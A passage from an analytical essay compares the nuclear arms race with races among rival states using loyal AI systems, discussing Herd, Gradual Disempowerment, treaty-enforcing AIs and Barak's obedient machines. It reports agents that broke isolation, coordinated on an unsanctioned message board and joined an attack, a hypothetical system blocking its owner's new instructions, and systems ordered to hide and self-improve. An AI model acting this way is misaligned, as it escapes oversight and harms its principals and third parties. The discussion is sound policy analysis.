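
The theory fits badly with what the United States did. Gavin points out in *Rethinking the Bomb* that a government that accepted the theory would have settled for a small arsenal and tolerated its own vulnerability. The United States instead kept seeking superiority, first in numbers and later in quality. Either American leaders made a prolonged mistake or the theory missed something.

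Glaser's distinction between rational and suboptimal arming helps to separate these possibilities. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), according to the summary in the journal International Security, Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. If so, the state should arm even though a race, or even a war, may follow. Otherwise, the build-up reduces the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely. Both sides in an arms race can therefore be acting rationally. In the missile example, going from 200 to 400 is rational because a side that stopped at 200 while the other went on would lose its ability to retaliate. Pursuing a force twice the size of a rival's is suboptimal if the rival can and will keep up.

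The distinction does not show who was loyal, since a self-interested officer can exaggerate a threat and still, by luck, obtain the force the country needed. Jervis and Glaser mostly blame the principals for the American excess. Murphy reports that they point to party politics and to a public wish to regain a lost superiority over the Soviet Union. An officer who carried out the resulting policy would be loyal.

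Jervis's explanation still gives the agents some part in the race. He also thought that defence analysts had an incentive to find weaknesses in the existing strategy and propose remedies, because that was their job. Such analysts obey instructions, but they have not been instructed to report that the country has enough weapons. In his 1978 article, Jervis added that cooperation becomes especially hard if a military-industrial complex makes a state value arms for their own sake, which is much closer to slack.

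### The case for seeking an advantage

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, reject the idea that American leaders were irrational for so long about something so important. According to Murphy's summary, they argue that the stalemate that emerged around 1960 was never permanent. Each side could hope to escape it by getting better at destroying the other's weapons, and the reward for success would have been enormous.

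Austin Long and Brendan Green provide some of the strongest evidence for this view. According to *Rethinking the Bomb*, they found that the United States spent heavily on intelligence for a first strike and developed new ways to track submarines and mobile missiles. Despite strenuous efforts, Soviet leaders became unsure that they could indefinitely maintain a force able to retaliate. If so, the submarines and mobile launchers that were supposed to end the race were less secure than many theorists assumed, and Soviet planners had a legitimate reason to keep building.

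On this account, the engineers who designed more accurate missiles and the officers who requested them were carrying out a deliberate policy. But the account explains the quality of the American force much better than its size. Most of this competition took place after the American stockpile peaked in 1967, and by 1989 the stockpile had fallen by more than a quarter. Better submarine tracking also does not justify aiming 69 warheads at one missile defence site.

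The presidents' own conduct could have left a loyal officer unsure what they wanted. Gavin quotes the historian James Cameron, who observed that Nixon hated the idea of mutual assured destruction but signed agreements that put it at the centre of relations with the Soviet Union. An officer who worked for superiority in 1972 was doing what the president privately preferred, despite the apparent meaning of the agreements.

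Matthew Kroenig makes a more direct case for damage limitation in a 2018 book, which The National Interest's *This Is Why America Needs Tons of Nuclear Weapons* reviews. He argues that a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks in a crisis, and so is more likely to get its way. This matters particularly to the United States, because it promises to protect distant allies and often has less at stake than its opponent. He estimates that a Russian first strike would cause 70 million American casualties, but that Russian retaliation after an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces would cause 28 million. If the United States made large cuts to its arsenal, he estimates that this retaliation would cause 82 million.

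A difference of 42 million casualties is a serious reason to want such forces, but the estimate depends on the United States striking first. The comparison also uses a fixed Russian arsenal, so, unlike Kent's study, it does not include the weapons Russia might add in response.

Experts disagreed about how difficult it would be to offset a defence. McGuire wrote in 1967 that technology was shifting in favour of defence, while Rothenberg, in the same volume, thought it greatly favoured offence. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in a published comment that neither man had given evidence for his belief, although their conclusions depended on these beliefs.

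Murphy's main objection to Lieber and Press is that no president could ever be certain enough of success to start a nuclear war. This is a strong argument against planning a surprise attack in peacetime, but a weaker one against McNamara's 1961 case for counterforce, which was that if war had already begun by accident, destroying some enemy weapons would save lives even if others survived. Murphy also goes too far in saying there is no evidence that the United States ever considered a disarming first strike. LeMay argued in writing that same year for the ability to strike first, and McNamara considered, then rejected, a force that could disarm the Soviet Union.

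The answer probably changed over time. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers and a few hundred strategic warheads, so an attack on its forces might have greatly reduced the damage to the United States, though not to Western Europe. It was arguably reasonable for leaders to seek that ability in the 1950s. Buying more missiles for this purpose became much harder to justify once the Soviet Union could put its own in silos and submarines, as McNamara had concluded by 1964.

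### Aims carried over from earlier wars

Murphy explains the choice of goal differently, without relying on clever strategy or domestic pressure. He borrows the idea of "muddling through" from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials rarely compare every possible policy against everything they value. They start from one or two familiar aims, consider a few small changes to existing policy, and ignore many of the consequences.

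Officials can usually correct a poor choice when they see the results. Murphy thinks this was impossible with nuclear strategy, because deterrence never visibly failed. In 1950, when both sides had only fission bombs, Truman's advisers called for "overwhelming atomic superiority" in a policy paper, NSC 68. That aim made some sense then, but Eisenhower's National Security Council carried the aims of superiority and victory into the age of the hydrogen bomb in 1953, and later administrations never seriously reconsidered them.

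This account also weakens the domestic explanation. Murphy points out that many Americans disliked nuclear weapons and supported disarmament, so a politician could have campaigned for a small deterrent force. In his view, Jervis and Glaser never show step by step how public pressure produced the strategy. But he may date the mistake too early, because he treats mutual destruction as a reality by August 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon that month, but for several more years it had very few ways to deliver one to the United States.

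If Murphy is right, the build-up needed no disloyalty at the start. The president's advisers chose a goal without thinking it through, and the planners took it seriously. But Murphy describes the familiar aims behind that goal as the values of military men used to conventional war, and senior officers took part in the council's work. The Air Force had also helped to write the loose instructions of 1948 that left nuclear planning to the military. Officers may therefore have helped to set their own goal, but Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and already believed that the purpose of a war was to win it.

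## What the case implies for AI systems that do what they are told

The argument from the nuclear arms race to AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Loyal agents ran the nuclear arms race.
2. The race left everyone less safe.
3. AI systems with intent alignment would be loyal agents of rival principals.
4. Intent alignment therefore does not prevent races of this kind.

The historical dispute bears mainly on the premise that loyal agents ran the arms race. That premise is not true of everyone involved, since Soviet factories delivered missiles that nobody had ordered. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that loyal service would have been enough to produce a dangerous race, which is easier to defend.

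The premise about safety needs separate support, because no country used a nuclear weapon in war after 1945 and some growth in a retaliatory force can make both sides safer. The premise is most plausible for the later growth, which made a possible war far more destructive without making either government much harder to attack. In 1959, Eisenhower feared that fallout from America's own weapons might destroy the United States.

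The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that replacing human servants with AI systems would leave the rivalry unchanged. Most of the recent debate is about this assumption.

### The conclusion without the nuclear example

If a historian proved that SAC had padded every requirement it submitted, the nuclear build-up would be a poor example of loyal agents racing, but it could still be true that intent alignment is not enough to prevent a race. Showing that requires only one possible case in which loyal agents race, such as two honest governments that each want to be able to destroy the other's missiles. History matters more for the stronger claim that rivals with loyal AI systems probably would race, which depends on how often leaders choose such goals and how much of a build-up would disappear without slack.

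There is also some experimental evidence that loyal service to one party can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one when they reached it. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much someone's own actions determine what happens next. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random.

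The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but its objective ignored the bystander's losses. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even in the same layout, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The bystander had no assistant and did not learn to fight back, so the experiment reproduces only the first half of a security dilemma.

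In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) expects the people who control the first very capable AI systems to make them follow orders. In his scenario, such systems spread unless someone uses an early lead to stop other projects, and each owner then has to fear that another will tell its system to hide, improve itself and attack first. Herd calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by turning on the others but all do worse if everyone does.

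Herd compares this situation with the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far with only nine nuclear powers. But a nuclear attacker has to expect retaliation from submarines, and Herd imagines an attack that leaves the victim unable to respond. One reader objected that if attacking first wins so easily, the first group to build such a system could also stop everyone else. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but thought decent owners would hesitate and ruthless ones would not. He later decided that the first group probably would act, and that a handful of governments with such systems might coexist for a while.

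### Gradual disempowerment and the AI diplomats

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not function without human participation. Once AI systems can do the work better, decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will lose out to those who do not. A government that waits for its ministers to deliberate might fall behind a rival that lets its AI systems decide in seconds. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this loss of human influence.

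Kulveit and colleagues' scenario goes further than the arms race argument. The leaders of two racing states still control their own states, but in this scenario people eventually lose that control as well.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a system truly aligned with someone would warn them that they were about to lose power and help them avoid it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, called this a good objection and said he was not certain of his own position. He thinks the answer depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He asked what would happen if several polities in a literal arms race each had its own AI diplomat.

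The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but Duvenaud suggested that sophisticated ones might instead compete to commit first. If one state can irrevocably commit to building until the other gives way, the other has a reason to commit sooner, and if both do, neither can stop. A less capable diplomat might also refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that its state would eventually lose out. That refusal could be loyal and might even be correct.

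Duvenaud also asked how much the states would have to give up to coordinate. If it is only a little, they might be fine, but if it is a lot, they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". Nuclear history has milder examples of this, such as McNamara and Obama, who both kept more weapons than they thought they needed, largely for political reasons.

Another participant pointed out that a treaty to end a race fails if half the decision-makers let their systems negotiate it and the other half think the idea is stupid. Greenblatt conceded that problems requiring coordination might differ from those that good advice can solve. His objection is therefore strongest when a leader can correct his mistake alone.

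### What honest advisers could change

Many of the mistakes in the nuclear build-up were of that kind. Eisenhower approved a high damage standard without seeing how many weapons it would require, and an adviser who could do the calculation in a minute might have changed his mind. Brezhnev's Politburo approved whatever came before it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase our effective control. It suggests that refusing to hand them over might be a grave mistake.

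Honest advisers would also remove padding, which can enlarge both arsenals when each side responds to the other. They could correct exaggerated estimates of the enemy too, if they had the evidence. An honest AI system with the CIA's photographs of August 1960 might still have predicted far too many Soviet missiles, but it could have stated more clearly how limited the evidence was.

*freeing thucydides* (2026) makes the most ambitious version of the opposing case, arguing that AI systems could end the security dilemma by negotiating and enforcing agreements. It starts from a standard idea in the study of war, that there is almost always some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries want the same territory, worth 100 to each, and one has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in which each side would suffer damage worth 10. On average, the stronger country would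 get 70 from the war and the weaker one 10. If they drew lots for the territory with the same odds, they would average 80 and 20.

Countries fight because they hide their true strength and cannot trust each other's promises. Within a country, courts and police make contracts credible, but no world institution can do the same for rival powers. According to *freeing thucydides*, an AI system that controls weapons might make promises between rivals credible, because its builders could strongly guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. The rival systems could inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), keep those weights in joint custody, or train a successor together.

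*freeing thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how the model will behave, and that one side might secretly sabotage the successor. But the governments could accept imperfect verification if the agreement was still better than the alternative. One reader added that such deals would weaken the competitive pressures behind gradual disempowerment. Another replied that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become intolerable and lead to war before anyone reaches a deal. The outcome may therefore depend on whether AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger of one side winning everything.

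### Why a loyal negotiator might not be believed

Intent alignment makes a system honest with its principal if the principal wants honesty, but it does not make the system honest with anyone else. Khrushchev wanted Americans to think he had far more missiles than he did. A system loyal to him would have helped with the bluff, and American negotiators who knew it was loyal would have had good reason to doubt what it told them.

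Promises raise the same difficulty. If a leader can order his system to break a treaty, the system's promise to keep it is no more reliable than the leader's. The enforcer in *freeing thucydides* would have to refuse such an order, so it could not just be the loyal agent of either government. Both governments might still want it to exist, and loyal systems might help them design it. But then the enforcer, rather than the loyal systems, would end the race, and the governments would first have to agree to give up some control. This supports the claim that intent alignment is not enough by itself, though such alignment might still make the remaining problem much easier.

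Verification can also be dangerous for the weaker side. If the Soviet Union had proved in 1961 that it had only four ICBM launchers, it would have undermined the case for a larger American missile force, but it would also have shown SAC that a first strike had an unusually good chance of success. A neutral system that could check Soviet forces without passing their locations to Washington might avoid this danger, if both sides trusted it to keep those locations secret.

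A deal might not be good for everyone else, either. *freeing thucydides* warns that if AI systems are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could agree to expropriate everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

### Barak's obedient machines

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is optimistic that AI systems can be made loyal, but he does not think loyalty guarantees a good outcome. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he assumes that developers will learn to build systems at any level of intelligence that follow the intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they have done. He lists a literal AI arms race among the dangers, along with government surveillance and too little investment in safety.

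He proposes asking whether any potential application of AI would be stabilising if everyone had it, including adversaries. Among nuclear weapons, missiles on submarines that nobody can find would probably pass the same test, while accurate missiles with several warheads would fail. But someone with authority has to ask the question and act on the answer. A loyal engineer could warn a president that a missile would be destabilising, but would build it if the president still wanted it.

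Barak also fears systems that are too obedient. He notes that disobedient employees have sometimes protected the public, and his example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who he says refused to launch a nuclear weapon. Petrov actually had no weapons to launch. He was on duty at an early-warning centre in 1983 when satellites appeared to detect American missiles, and he reported the alert as a false alarm. Soviet leaders presumably did not want to start a war over a faulty satellite, so Petrov arguably served their intentions even if he departed from procedure. A system might do the same if it understood its principal's purpose, but not if it only followed procedure.

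Barak's example of Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets about American surveillance, is harder for a loyal system to match, because Snowden acted against his superiors' wishes. Barak suggests requiring government systems to put the constitution and other laws ahead of any official's orders. This could protect citizens from their own government, but it would restrain an arms race only if the laws themselves limited the build-up of arms.

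Most of the replies questioned whether developers could achieve the loyalty Barak assumed. One critic argued that flawed training can make a system very capable without making it reliably obedient, and that a system that behaves well on average may only appear loyal. Another worried that an obedient system might prevent its owner from issuing new instructions to make sure it completed the current ones. Barak thought such systems would have enough common sense to avoid this. The second critic also thought spreading very capable systems widely would be even more dangerous than leaving them in government hands, because more people could order an attack.

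### Careers, copies and narrow rules

Unlike SAC's officers, an AI system has no pension, no prospect of promotion and no service whose budget it hopes to protect. It therefore lacks the most familiar motives for padding a requirement, but its developer may still have them. Suppose a company sells computing power to a defence ministry and also trains the system that advises the ministry how much to buy. The company would be in something like Ustinov's position, as a supplier with great influence over the customer's orders.

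A planning system could acquire the bias without anyone intending it. If trainers reward it whenever experienced officers approve of its plans, it may learn to plan for a 97 per cent chance of destruction where the guidance requires 90. It would then resemble a general who sincerely believes his own inflated estimate. Political factions could also shape the system directly. Duvenaud imagines a government whose system receives muddled instructions, some about world peace and some about domestic interests, while rival groups compete to edit them. The system never achieves international cooperation and ends up serving the growth of one power structure.

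An AI system would at least be easier to test than a general. An auditor could give it the same list of airfields twice, once with Air Force bombers available and once with Navy submarines, and see whether its estimate of the threat changed. The auditor could also run it a thousand times to check whether its errors nearly always favoured more weapons. A fresh copy of a planning system might also rework a war plan overnight, a job that took Cheney's team about 18 months.

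Copies of an AI system also tend to share the same mistakes. During the missile gap, the American agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 Soviet launchers to 700, so readers could tell that at least one was badly wrong. If every agency had used a copy of the same system, they might all have forecast 400. And when rival governments inspect each other's systems, each has to establish that the copy it received matches the system in use.

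Narrow rules could be a more serious problem than self-interest. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper's defenders argued that most AI systems will serve institutions, not individual people. Greenblatt agreed that aligning every system with an organisation's mission would be dangerous, but he expected the people in charge to guard their own power too carefully to allow it.

An AI system serving only the targeting office in Omaha might have aimed 69 warheads at the missile defence site outside Moscow because the office's rules required it. A system serving the president could have asked what the attack was for. It could also have read the whole plan and noticed that weapons assigned elsewhere would already stop the Soviet tanks. But someone would have had to give it access to every part of the plan and ask for the total, and secrecy had long discouraged both.

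### Loyalty and rivalry in 2026

The premise that AI agents would be loyal does not hold for current systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR examined how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that hundreds of them had joined the attack.

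Rivalry can make loyalty harder to achieve. Greenblatt considered two companies with equal prospects, only one of which cares about keeping people in control. Either might be ahead by up to three months. If alignment is already solved, the careful company loses almost nothing by insisting on control, and wins about half the time. If it is not solved, Greenblatt supposes that the careful company stops for a month to work on it, with a 50 per cent chance of success. The company then stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which happens a third of the time, so it wins with people still in control in one case out of six. These are rough guesses and assume a winner-takes-all race, but they illustrate why a company might skip work it knows is important.

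Two laboratories have made proposals that bear on this rivalry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported the same month that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that laboratories agree on such limits.
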